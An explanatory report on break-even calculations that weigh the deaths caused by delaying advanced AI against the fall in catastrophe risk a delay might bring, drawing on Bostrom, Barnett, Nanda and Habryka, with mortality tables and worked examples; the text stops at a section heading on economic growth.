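# Weighing deaths from delayed AI against a lower risk of catastrophe: how the break-even calculations work

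## What is being compared

Writers on advanced AI use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, and superintelligence for systems that far surpass people. Such systems might cure most diseases and make the world much richer, but they might also kill everyone. If they can deliver those benefits, people die during each year of delay who could have been saved. If the danger is also real, a year spent making the systems safer may save more lives than are lost to the delay. Over the past two decades, philosophers and economists have tried to compare the two numerically, often by asking how much safer a delay would have to make the technology to be worthwhile.

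### The two sides

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Most of them die of ageing and disease, and Bostrom expects superintelligent systems to speed up medicine enough to treat both. His examples include cancer therapies without the side effects of chemotherapy and treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knows what share of these people advanced AI would save, or how soon after its arrival, so 62 million is the most deaths that a year of delay could add at present death rates.

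The comparison can also be made in *life-years* instead of deaths. A life-year is one year lived by one person. A treatment that lets a 30-year-old live to 80 instead of dying now adds 50 life-years, while one that does the same for a 78-year-old adds two, although each prevents one death now.

Models that track people over time also require a *mortality hazard*, the chance per year that a person dies. Bostrom gives a hazard of 0.05 to 0.08% a year for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If medicine could hold everyone at about 0.07% permanently, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). For people today he assumes an average of 40 remaining years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. About 0.77% of the world's population actually dies each year (the crude death rate), so the assumed hazard is about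 three times as high. The two differ because deaths are concentrated in old age and most people alive are not yet old. When comparing published calculations, it helps to check which figure each one uses, since the choice alone can triple the estimated loss from a year's delay.

The other side of the comparison is the danger of the technology itself. The calculations mostly treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single event, the *launch*, when people put it to wide use, its benefits begin, and humanity runs its one-off risk. For example, if companies would otherwise release a system in January 2030 that can run medical research by itself, a one-year *delay* moves the launch to January 2031. Bostrom grants that advanced AI may instead arrive through a long series of releases, but he expects the reasoning to still apply.

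*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths, although no possible outcome has exactly that many people dying. Some writers also count outcomes in which humans survive but lose control of the world, which raises their risk figures without adding expected deaths.

Changes in this risk are measured in *percentage points*, which are absolute differences between two probabilities. A fall from 2% to 1% is one percentage point, and so is a fall from 50% to 49%. The first halves the risk and the second cuts it by only a fiftieth, but each saves 80 million lives in expectation, so break-even calculations use points rather than relative terms such as "half as risky".

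### Roulette and surgery

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps several months to live. Death is unlikely on any given day, but the small daily risks add up. With the operation, the patient may die on the table or may gain many years in better health. Critics of AI companies often use Russian roulette as the comparison instead. Bostrom thinks this is wrong because someone who declines to play roulette is unharmed, whereas people will keep dying of existing causes if they decline to build advanced AI.

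The comparison with surgery is useful because it separates the question of whether to take the risk from the question of when. The best time to operate depends on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, how quickly the disease is advancing, and how much the patient dislikes a gamble. Roulette has no equivalent of these factors. For AI, progress in safety research corresponds to a better surgeon becoming available.

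The surgery analogy fits less well in other respects. A patient consents to surgery and risks one life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. The statistician Olle Häggström makes a similar point in *full speed ahead*. He doubts that anyone could learn people's real preferences about such a gamble and build them into an optimisation like Bostrom's. A defender might reply that people are confused about what they want and that the model reflects their true interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he does not favour it when it gives people radical life extension along with a 95% chance that everybody dies.

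Each living person has a fatal condition, but humanity as a whole does not, because children replace their parents. How much this matters depends on whose lives count. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is good or bad according to how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On the *total view*, all lives count, including those that will exist only if humanity survives. If a launch kills everyone in 2030, a woman who would have been born in 2150 never exists. Her missing life is part of the damage on the total view but not on a person-affecting view, since there is nobody who has lost it.

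Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the other for later work. That choice makes an early launch much more attractive, as he had recognised in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of that book, the person-affecting perspective favours speed because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

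### Why the change in risk matters

When deciding whether to delay AI, the size of the catastrophe risk matters less than how far it would fall during the delay. Public argument about AI tends to focus on the size of the risk.

If launching this year and launching next year both carry a 40% risk, because nobody learns anything useful in between, waiting loses up to 62 million lives without reducing the risk. If the risk is instead 5% and a year of work would lower it to 3%, the two-point reduction saves 160 million lives in expectation, against the same loss of at most 62 million. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile only in the second case, even though the risk is much higher in the first.

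The total risk of catastrophe matters for deciding whether to launch superintelligence at all, which is a separate question from when to launch it. Bostrom's simplest calculation compares 40 more years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 for those who survive its launch. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the catastrophe risk. This holds whenever the risk is below about 97%. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so a reader could accept all its numbers and still want to wait ten years. Bostrom draws the same distinction and models timing separately.

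Total risk still affects the timing question, though less directly. It limits how far the risk can fall, since a 1% risk cannot drop by two points. It may also affect how fast the risk falls. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it cuts a 50% risk by five points but a 2% risk by only 0.2 points, so people who think the danger is great have more to gain from the same research.

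A high total risk also reduces the expected deaths from waiting. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, address the deaths from delay on a page of the book's website titled *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*. They argue that people would die during a delay, but that superintelligence would kill the same people it was supposed to save. They regard that outcome as almost certain, but the argument also applies at lower probabilities, with a smaller effect. If launch has a 90% chance of killing everyone, a person who dies during the delay had at most a one in ten chance of being saved by an earlier launch, and the expected deaths from a year's delay fall from 62 million to about 6 million.

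In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes *safety progress*, the ability to develop new AI capabilities safely, *risk evaluation*, the ability to track how dangerous a development is, and *capability restraint*, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but wrote this in a personal capacity.) A delay is an act of capability restraint, and it lowers the risk at launch only if researchers make safety progress during the wait, or if better evaluation stops people from launching a system they would wrongly have trusted. A year's delay is therefore mostly wasted if safety researchers stop work along with everyone else.

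The risk of waiting can also grow. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that delay tends to lower the overall risk of extinction when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks. Because this rule compares total risks, it can favor delay even when research cannot lower the risk from AI, in which case a large AI risk is no reason to wait. Binder (2021), in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, compares rates instead. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk.

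### What to fix before any arithmetic

"Delay AI" can mean many different policies, and their harms and benefits differ enough that a number calculated for one may be useless for another.

The number of deaths to count against a delay depends on what is delayed. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) asks AI developers to give up work on systems that rapidly improve themselves but to keep building specialised models such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some of the medical benefit would then continue, so the count should include only deaths that general superintelligence would have prevented and specialised tools would not. The count would be higher for a halt to all AI research. It also matters whether people delay building a system or delay using one they have built, because in the second case safety researchers can study the system itself during the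 delay.

The length of a delay depends on who stops. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for slowing the most advanced AI work but rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop it first. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland, who writes for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If one country stops for five years and another launches after two, the world has had a two-year delay, and a different government is in charge of the launch. Any estimate of the risk removed should therefore be based on the delay that actually results.

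Proposals set the length of a delay by either a date or a condition. The AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The length of that delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. It would be ten years if the answer is 2030 and five if it is 2035. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nobody can say in advance how long that would take, so a calculation for this kind of pause has to average over a range of lengths.

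The comparison also depends on what the alternative to launching now is, and the most common mistake is to treat a delay as never building the technology. At present rates, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, some of whom an earlier launch might have saved. Never building advanced AI would withhold its benefits from all 8 billion people now alive and everyone after them. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* calls the choice between now and never a false dichotomy, which is correct logically but holds in practice only if a pause would eventually end.

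In late 2026 people still disagreed about delaying AI. In November Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop it too much, and that a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Less than three weeks later, on the same forum, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence, and that a pause would probably bring on a long slump because AI depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart. Bostrom's emphasis is closer to wolajacy's, although many of his own models favour a brief pause before full deployment. Grace and wolajacy disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Grace compares a halt with unchecked development,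 while wolajacy compares launching soon with never launching. Both could be right, because the same stop may be well worthwhile if it lasts five years and lowers the risk, but do far more harm than good if it is permanent.

Once the choice is fixed, the calculation starts with one year's deaths and one year's fall in risk. These give a first break-even rate, which is the fall in catastrophe risk, in percentage points per year of delay, at which delaying and not delaying are equally good. The next steps refine the estimate of the losses by working out which deaths a delay would really cause and what the lost economic growth is worth. The report then turns to the hardest input, how much risk a year of delay removes, and to the question of how long to wait. It next covers the moral choices about which people count, how far ahead to look and how much to dislike a gamble, and then checks who loses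 from the delay and who bears the risk. It ends with the chance that a pause fails, the other ways of cutting the risk, and a test of which inputs change the result.

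## Setting one year's deaths against one year's fall in risk

The simplest break-even calculation uses only the number of people who die in a year and the number alive. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) gives 63 million deaths for 2025 and a world population of about 8.2 billion, so about 0.77% of people die in a year. Suppose that only people alive today count, that every death counts equally, and that advanced AI would have prevented all 63 million deaths. A year of delay then has to cut catastrophe risk by about 0.77 percentage points to break even.

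### Where the 0.77 comes from

If *N* people are alive and launching now kills everyone with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is *pN*. Waiting a year lowers that probability to *q*, but *D* people die in the meantime, so the expected number of deaths is *D* + *qN*. The two totals are equal when *p* − *q* = *D*/*N*, which means the fall in risk over the year equals the crude death rate. Waiting therefore leads to fewer expected deaths only if the risk falls by more than the crude death rate.

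This version leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a launch might have killed the same people who die during the delay. Counting each death only once gives *D* + *q*(*N* − *D*) expected deaths with a delay, and lowers the required fall in risk to (*D*/*N*) × (1 − *q*). If *q*, the risk remaining after the delay, is 2%, the correction is trivial and the threshold is 0.75 percentage points. If *q* is 50%, the threshold halves to 0.38 points, so calculations that start from a high risk should include the correction.

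The population figures are more certain than anything else in the calculation. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies, gives the same rate, with 8.30 billion people and 7.7 deaths per 1,000. Both sources rely on the United Nations' 2024 population figures, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence. The UN's estimates stop at 2023, so the deaths for 2025 are a projection. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026) lists the next update as expected in July 2027. An error of four million deaths would move the threshold by about 0.05 percentage points.

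A crude death rate depends heavily on how old a population is. Our World in Data points out that an older country reports a higher rate than a younger one even if people of each age are equally likely to die in both. In INED's table, Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people and Africa has 7.5, although life expectancy is about 15 years longer in Europe. Doing the same calculation for each continent would give a threshold of 1.14 percentage points for Europe and 0.75 for Africa, but this difference is a poor guide to where people most need better medicine. The world threshold will probably also rise as populations age, since Ritchie and Mathieu expect annual deaths to keep rising for decades.

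How difficult it is to cut the risk by 0.77 points in a year of safety work depends on the starting risk. The table below applies the uncorrected rule at today's death rate.

| Catastrophe risk if launched now | Share of that risk a one-year delay must remove | Longest delay that could break even, if it removed all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 1.3 years |
| 2% | 38% | 2.6 years |
| 4% | 19% | 5.2 years |
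| 10% | 8% | 13 years |

Below a risk of 0.77%, no one-year delay can pass the test, however productive the year is.

### Barnett's ten-year pause

Matthew Barnett, who argues for speeding up AI development, used this kind of arithmetic in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He had published a post arguing that the usual case for delay rests on an attachment to the human species more than on concern for individuals, and that slowing AI down would cost the lives of people who exist now. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. The claim about lives holds, he wrote, only if existential risk is low enough or if going slower hardly changes it. (Existential risk normally includes permanent ruin as well as extinction, but Barnett's calculation treats it as a chance that everyone dies.)

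Barnett based his reply on a figure from Nanda's writing. In *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, Nanda (2022) argued that at least a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within his lifetime, along with at least a 0.1% chance of one from biological threats, is enough to justify the main practical conclusions of effective altruism. Barnett assumed a 2% risk and a ten-year pause that halves it, which he called optimistic. The pause therefore lowers the risk by one percentage point, which saves 82 million expected lives.

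For the cost, he took the present 63 million deaths a year, noted a projected rise to about 74 million in 2035, and used 68 million as the average. Ten years of that is 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, about eight times what the pause saves. (A strict count of people alive at the start would leave out babies born during the pause. At INED's infant mortality rate about 34 million of them would die before their first birthday, so the correction takes off roughly 5%.)

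Barnett added that a two-year pause would also fail, even if it still halved the risk. He is right, though by a far smaller margin. A two-year pause would lead to about 126 million deaths at present rates, against the same 82 million lives saved. A one-year pause that halved a 2% risk would lead to 63 million deaths, so it would save more lives than it lost. The break-even length is about 16 months.

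The ten-year pause fails however well it works, because the starting risk is assumed to be only 2%. At that level, even a pause that makes AI perfectly safe cannot break even if it lasts much longer than two and a half years. If the risk starts at 20% and a ten-year pause halves it, the risk falls by ten percentage points. That saves 820 million expected lives, more than the same 680 million deaths from the delay.

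Nanda replied that the figure Barnett had borrowed was a lower bound he considered easy to defend, not his estimate. His 2022 argument needed only a lower bound, because if a 1% risk justifies working on the problem, so does any higher risk. In a break-even calculation, however, using a lower bound as the estimate biases the result against delay. Barnett had acknowledged that he did not know Nanda's actual estimate, but the example still shows only what follows at 2%.

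On the rule itself the two men agreed. Nanda accepted that if a pause lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, and future lives have no value at all, then pausing is bad on utilitarian grounds. He expected a reduction notably larger than that, while conceding on reflection that this was a more controversial belief than his lower bound. He also thought a true pause was close to impossible, and that other policies could achieve many of the same benefits while letting much more biotechnology research continue. (Rounding 0.77 up to 1, as people in these exchanges often do, raises the bar by about 19 million lives a year.)

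They disagree mostly about how much a year of delay would achieve. Barnett has elsewhere put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%. At that figure, a one-year pause would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to break even, and he is very sceptical that it would make a meaningful difference. In later comments, he acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

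In his 2025 post, Barnett also suggested that someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has a pragmatic personal reason to want AI sooner, while someone who puts it above 50% would be rational to want delay. The break-even rule does not support drawing a line by the size of the risk alone. At a risk of 15%, a year's delay is worthwhile under the rule if it removes about a twentieth of that risk, so someone could accept that figure and still favour waiting unless they also believed that waiting would reduce the risk very little. Barnett does believe this, and his conclusion depends on it more than on the 15% figure.

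He also qualified the eight-to-one ratio. He noted that delay would mainly cause deaths among old people, whereas the risk from AI is the same at every age. Extinction might be quicker and less painful than the diseases of old age, but most people might still prefer to die of old age because it is more natural and humanity survives. He concluded that, for people alive now, the costs and benefits do not clearly favour a pause.

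### Whether a 1% rule would end in extinction

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has argued that the rule is reckless if people follow it consistently. In his view, people who would slow AI down only if each year of slowing lowers extinction risk by more than one percentage point are accepting at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for speed. He concluded that this policy would more likely than not end humanity within a century. That is correct if the risk recurs every year. The chance of surviving 100 years with a 1% risk in each is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of extinction. With the more exact yearly risk of 0.77%, the chance of extinction is 54%.

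Another commenter replied that the gamble need not recur, because they expected few situations other than AI in which people could trade human control of the future for much longer lives. The commenter also argued that someone who wants as many living people as possible to reach a great age would not keep taking risks that together make extinction likely, unless there were no safer way to achieve that goal.

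The reply is convincing if the launch is a single event, because the rule then limits how much extra risk people can accept for each year they bring it forward. Moving the launch from 2040 to 2030 could justify at most about ten extra percentage points of risk, and there is no second launch to bring forward afterwards. To reach Habryka's 63%, people would have to bring the launch forward by a century and accept the maximum extra risk for every year. Almost everyone alive today would be dead by the end of that century anyway, so for someone who counts only present people, accepting that risk is less absurd than it sounds.

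This comparison works less well if advanced AI arrives as a series of dangerous releases. Ten releases that each carry a 1% risk of extinction carry a 9.6% risk together, and a person who approved them one at a time might never notice the total. The calculation then has to compare the risk of the whole series with and without the delay.

The rule also sets no maximum risk at launch. If the risk is 30% today and would fall by half a point a year for 50 years, reaching 5%, each year's reduction is slightly too small to offset that year's deaths. Under the rule, launching immediately at 30% is therefore better than waiting. Whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on whose lives count, because many people alive now would not live to benefit from the safer launch, but everyone born later would.

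Habryka rejects the premise that future people do not matter. He wrote that if he accepted it, the case for slowing AI would look a lot weaker, because building AGI is probably the best chance people alive today have of living for a very long time. On that premise, he thought rushing would probably make sense at any extinction risk below about 50% if the alternative were to wait 50 years or more.

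Habryka supported this with survival figures generated by ChatGPT, in which about 4 billion of the people alive in 2025 are dead by 2055. That would require an average of 133 million deaths a year, which is much too high. It is more than twice the present number, and the projection Barnett used reaches only 74 million in 2035. If fewer people die each year than these figures imply, waiting would lead to fewer deaths than he assumed, and the argument for rushing is weaker than he made it.

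Someone can accept a threshold of 1% a year and still support delay. The commenter who answered Habryka thought that even by this standard it would probably make sense to wait around ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, especially if less capable systems under human control could reduce deaths in the meantime. They put the chance that the world would spend and delay nearly as much as the 1% rule justifies at about 7%. For someone with those beliefs about the risk, whether the threshold should be 1% or lower makes little difference to what to do now.

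### What the simple version assumes

The figure of 0.77 points holds only under the following assumptions. Dropping them moves the break-even rate in different directions.

- Advanced AI prevents every death from the day of the launch; if it saves fewer people, or takes years to save them, the rate falls.
- A death at 85 counts as much as a death at 5; if life-years count instead and lifespans stay ordinary, the rate falls.
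- A catastrophe kills everyone; if some people survive, each point of risk is worth fewer lives and the rate rises.
- Only people alive now count; if future generations count too, the rate falls, and some writers would accept a year's delay for 0.1 points or much less.
- A successful launch prevents deaths and does nothing else; if it also makes people richer, delay costs the survivors something and the rate rises.
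- A 1% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 1% of people; for those who think it worse, the rate falls.
- The death rate stays constant during the delay; an ageing population raises the rate, and ordinary medical progress lowers it.
- Waiting brings no dangers of its own; if it does, the rate rises.
- The pause holds for as long as planned; if it may collapse early or hand the lead to someone more careless, a successful pause has to achieve more to make up for the failures.

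## Working out which deaths a delay would cause

The threshold of 0.77 percentage points comes from attributing every death during a year of delay to the delay. A more realistic count depends on who would be dying when AI's treatments reached patients, how many of them the treatments would save, and how much longer those people would live.

### How many people alive today will die, and when

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* breaks down the UN's population projection for 2026 by age. About 584 million people are 70 or older, and 4.4 billion are 30 or older. Heart disease and stroke are the leading causes of death, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) lists Alzheimer's and other dementias among the top five for people aged 60 and over. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects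 that more than half of deaths will occur at age 80 or higher by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

Published totals give a rough count of how many people alive today will die by a given year. INED puts the birth rate at 16 per 1,000 people, or about 133 million births a year. If births stay near that level, 3.2 billion people will be born by 2050. Added to today's 8.3 billion, they would bring the population to 11.5 billion if nobody died. The UN projection for 2050 in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* is 9.66 billion, which implies about 1.8 billion deaths by then. Perhaps 130 million of those will be among people not yet born, leaving 1.7 billion among people alive today.

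The table applies the same subtraction to the UN's later totals and adjusts the results to round numbers of years. The ten-year figure comes from the projected annual deaths that Barnett used. The last column gives the ChatGPT figures Habryka relied on.

| Years from now | People alive today who will have died | Share of people alive today | ChatGPT's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 billion | 8% | 0.65 billion |
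| 20 | 1.4 billion | 17% | 2.0 billion |
| 30 | 2.2 billion | 27% | 4.0 billion |
| 40 | 3.2 billion | 39% | 6.1 billion |
| 50 | 4.2 billion | 51% | 7.1 billion |

The table can be partly checked against a Census Bureau projection that 19.6% of the world's population, or about 2 billion people, will be 65 or older in 2060. Those people are all at least 30 now. About 4.3 billion people are that old today, so about 2.3 billion of them will have died by 2060. The table implies about 2.6 billion deaths at all ages by then, which leaves about 0.3 billion deaths among people now under 30, a plausible number.

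ChatGPT's figures are about right for a ten-year delay, but nearly double what they should be for delays of 30 and 40 years. Even after the 50-year delay in Habryka's argument, about half of the people alive today would still be alive.

Bostrom's constant mortality hazard of 2.5% a year overstates early deaths. At that hazard, 22% of people die within ten years and 63% within 40, compared with 8% and 39% in the table. Assuming a constant hazard therefore makes a pause of a few years look much deadlier than it would be.

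### The lag between launch and treatment

Suppose that a launch in 2030 leads to effective treatments in 2040. If the launch slips to 2031, the treatments slip to 2041, and the delay causes the deaths of people who would have been saved in 2040. People who die in the 2030s would die with or without the delay. The lag between launch and treatments therefore changes which year's deaths the delay causes, but a one-year delay still causes one year's deaths.

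If that later year falls within the next few decades, the loss will be larger, because today's people will be older, even though fewer of them will be alive. Deaths among people now alive rise from about 60 million a year at present to roughly 70 million in ten years and 80 million in 20, so a lag of ten to 20 years raises the death toll of a year's delay by a sixth to a third. The number must eventually fall as fewer of these people remain.

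Nobody knows how long the lag between launching superintelligence and lower death rates would be. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. Yet most of his models assume that mortality drops as soon as superintelligence is launched, although its treatments would face the same trials and the same shortage of clinics. A superintelligent system might design better trials, or predict a drug's effects so well that regulators ask for less evidence. But it could not make patients age faster, so a therapy meant to add 30 years of life would still take about 30 years to prove itself directly, and regulators would have to accept some earlier sign that it works. A lag of two to 20 years seems reasonable, but the low end would require both very good predictions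 and regulators who are very willing to accept less evidence.

In Bostrom's framework, adding a lag between the launch and the treatments would affect when to launch less than one might expect. With a constant hazard, each extra year of waiting means that 2.5% of the people who would otherwise have reached the treatments die first, however long the lag is. The lag mainly reduces how much people gain from a launch.

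A delay still causes deaths when a treatment is distributed slowly. Suppose coverage rises from zero to 80% of patients over 20 years, by four percentage points a year. If the treatment arrives a year late, coverage is four points lower in each of those 20 years, and the shortfalls add up to 80% of one year's preventable deaths. The delay causes as many deaths as it would if coverage jumped straight to 80%, but spreads them over two decades.

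Governments could reduce the loss by doing some of the slow work during the delay, such as building clinics, reforming trials and agreeing on ways to measure ageing. If a year of this work shortened the lag after launch by six months, a one-year delay would cause only six months' worth of deaths. What a pause covers therefore matters, because a halt that also stopped medical research would lose this benefit.

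### How many of those deaths AI would prevent

The next step is to multiply the deaths in the relevant year by three fractions: the share that the new treatments could prevent, the chance that AI produces such treatments, and the share of patients who get them. The second fraction assumes that the launch does not end in catastrophe, because the break-even rule already accounts for that possibility through the correction for Yudkowsky and Soares's point.

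Bostrom is optimistic about the first fraction, the share of deaths that AI could prevent. He notes that besides curing ageing, superintelligence might reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicidal depression. His estimate of 1,400 years doesn't include those reductions. If he is right, AI could prevent nearly every death. If AI only produces better drugs for particular diseases, the share is much lower, partly because an old person saved from a stroke may soon die of cancer or dementia.

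The share of patients a treatment reaches deserves more attention than it usually gets. Nearly 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, about 8% of all deaths. Daily Sabah's *Global relapse in child mortality sees 4.9M under 5 dead in 2024* (2026) reports that UN agencies and the World Bank found that better access to health care and low-cost measures could have prevented most of these deaths. The United Nations lists vaccination, skilled birth attendants and nutritional supplements among the measures that would save millions of lives over a decade. These measures already exist but do not reach the children who die for lack of them, and a better drug would not help those children unless it were also easier to deliver.

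AI might still save such children by making their countries richer, or by giving a village health worker the skill of a specialist. But anyone who counts their deaths against a delay should say which of these they have in mind, because inventing new medicines is not enough. Treatments for ageing would have the same problem, at least at first. If rejuvenation required months of hospital care, many people in poor countries would miss out for years, however well it worked.

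### Counting life-years instead of deaths

Under present medicine, most people who die in a year are old and would not have lived much longer if doctors had saved them. A 65-year-old can expect to live another 18 years today, up from 11 in 1950, according to UN figures reported by Inter Press Service. Someone who dies at 80 loses fewer years than that, while a baby who dies loses about 70. This is why disorders of newborn babies account for more lost years of life than any other cause, although heart disease kills far more people.

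Some of the additional years would be spent in poor health. The Census Bureau expects life expectancy to rise faster than healthy life expectancy, and reports that 73% of Americans aged 65 or older had at least two chronic conditions in 2016–2019. Counting quality-adjusted life-years would therefore further reduce the loss from late deaths, unless the new treatments also restored people's health.

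A catastrophe, by contrast, kills people of every age. Bostrom considers a modest scenario in which superintelligence leaves the ageing process alone and adds only 20 years, raising the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60. Someone who dies during the delay then misses about 20 years, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses 60. A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.77 × 20/60, or about 0.26 percentage points, a third of the original threshold. (In this scenario launching is better than never launching only if the catastrophe risk is below 33%, compared with 97% in the scenario with a cure for ageing.)

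If AI does cure ageing, the old lose almost as many years by dying as the young. An 80-year-old who dies a month before the cure loses about 1,400 years, as does a child killed in a catastrophe. The break-even rate therefore returns to 0.77 points. Counting life-years favours delay only to the extent that ageing remains uncured.

This result assumes that the treatments can make old people young again. If they only stop further ageing, an 80-year-old keeps the health and mortality risk of an 80-year-old and gains perhaps a decade or two, while a 20-year-old gains centuries. The old people who die during a one-year delay would then lose comparatively little, but everyone else would be a year older when their ageing stopped and would have a slightly higher risk of death from then on. Predictions that AI will "cure ageing" often don't specify whether ageing would be reversed or only stopped.

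### What medicine would achieve anyway

Medicine will improve during a delay even without advanced AI. The United Nations expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, about half the 8.4-year gain of the previous three decades. The projected deaths already reflect this improvement, so subtracting it would count it twice. Only progress beyond the projection reduces the loss from a delay.

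Recent evidence gives little reason to expect such progress from ordinary public health. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* finds that many indicators are still improving, but too slowly to meet the health targets governments set for 2030. Daily Sabah reports that progress on child mortality was stalling even before donors cut their aid budgets.

A breakthrough against ageing would be different. Bostrom accepts that one might come from specialised AI or from research without AI, and that it could postpone the best launch date considerably. It could do so even before it arrived, as long as people could see it coming. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for safety research would then involve five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at a tenth of it. That would cause about as many deaths as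 nine and a half years at today's risk, slightly fewer than a ten-year wait would cause now.

He also ran his model with mortality falling to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, even before anyone deploys it. The best pause became longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains in his model come early in the pause and partly because he discounted future years at 3%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause became much longer in cases where the risk remained high.

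Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, but he does not estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because medical progress could matter as much as the pace of safety research for a long delay, and he treats safety research in far more detail. He expects any sudden change in mortality just before launch to be an increase, because systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. When he doubled the hazard to one in 20, the best pauses became somewhat shorter.

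People can also choose to speed up medicine during a delay. In the exchange with Habryka, one commenter proposed spending the AI industry's research budget on longevity instead, with almost no risk of extinction. Habryka thought that investment in AGI would do much better at extending lives, since humanity is poor at turning money into medical progress on demand. That may well be true of a sudden, large increase in funding. But longevity research does not have to beat AGI to be useful during a pause, because every death that it or a specialised AI tool prevents is one fewer that the delay causes.

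### An example with low, middle and high inputs

The table below combines these steps for a delay of one year. The inputs are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range of views.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag from launch to treatments | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Deaths among today's people in the year affected | 80 million | 70 million | 60 million |
| Share that the treatments could prevent | 40% | 70% | 95% |
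| Chance that AI produces them | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of patients reached | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those saved whom other medicine would save anyway | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| **Deaths caused by the delay** | 2.4 million | 15 million | 44 million |
| **Break-even rate, counting deaths** | 0.03 points | 0.19 points | 0.53 points |
| **Break-even rate in life-years, if AI adds 20 years** | 0.01 points | 0.08 points | 0.19 points |
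| **Break-even rate in life-years, if AI cures ageing** | 0.33 points | 0.59 points | 0.68 points |

In the middle case, 70 million × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 comes to about 15 million deaths. Dividing that by 8.3 billion people gives a break-even rate of 0.19 percentage points, about a quarter of the simple rule's threshold. At Barnett's estimate of a 4% extinction risk, a one-year pause would then have to remove about a twentieth of the risk to break even, compared with a fifth under the simple rule.

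The low and high death counts differ by a factor of 18. Nearly all of this comes from the four percentages, since the lag changes the yearly deaths by only a third, and in the opposite direction. Because the inputs are related, these extremes are more plausible than the product of several pessimistic or optimistic guesses would normally be. A system that could cure ageing would probably also shorten the trials and make its treatments cheap. It might also be more dangerous, so someone who adopts the high column may need to revise their estimate of catastrophe risk.

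The last row varies much less. If AI might cure ageing, doubts about whether the treatments will work or reach people reduce the years lost to a delay, but they also reduce the years that a catastrophe would destroy. In the middle case, each person has about a 29% chance of living 1,400 more years and otherwise lives 40, for an average of 440. A catastrophe would therefore destroy 3.65 trillion life-years, and the delay would lose 21.6 billion, or 0.59% of that total. Even in the low column, where a person has only a 6% chance of the longer life, the rate is 0.33 points. Scepticism about AI medicine therefore reduces the apparent harm of delay much more for someone counting deaths than for someone counting life-years, provided that the person counting life-years values the thousandth extra year as much as the first extra year.

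## Turning lost economic growth into welfare and deaths

A delay also costs the survivors any extra income that advanced AI would have brought them. Economists can express that loss as lost welfare, measured in life-years, or estimate how many people die because they or their countries are poorer.

### From income to life-years

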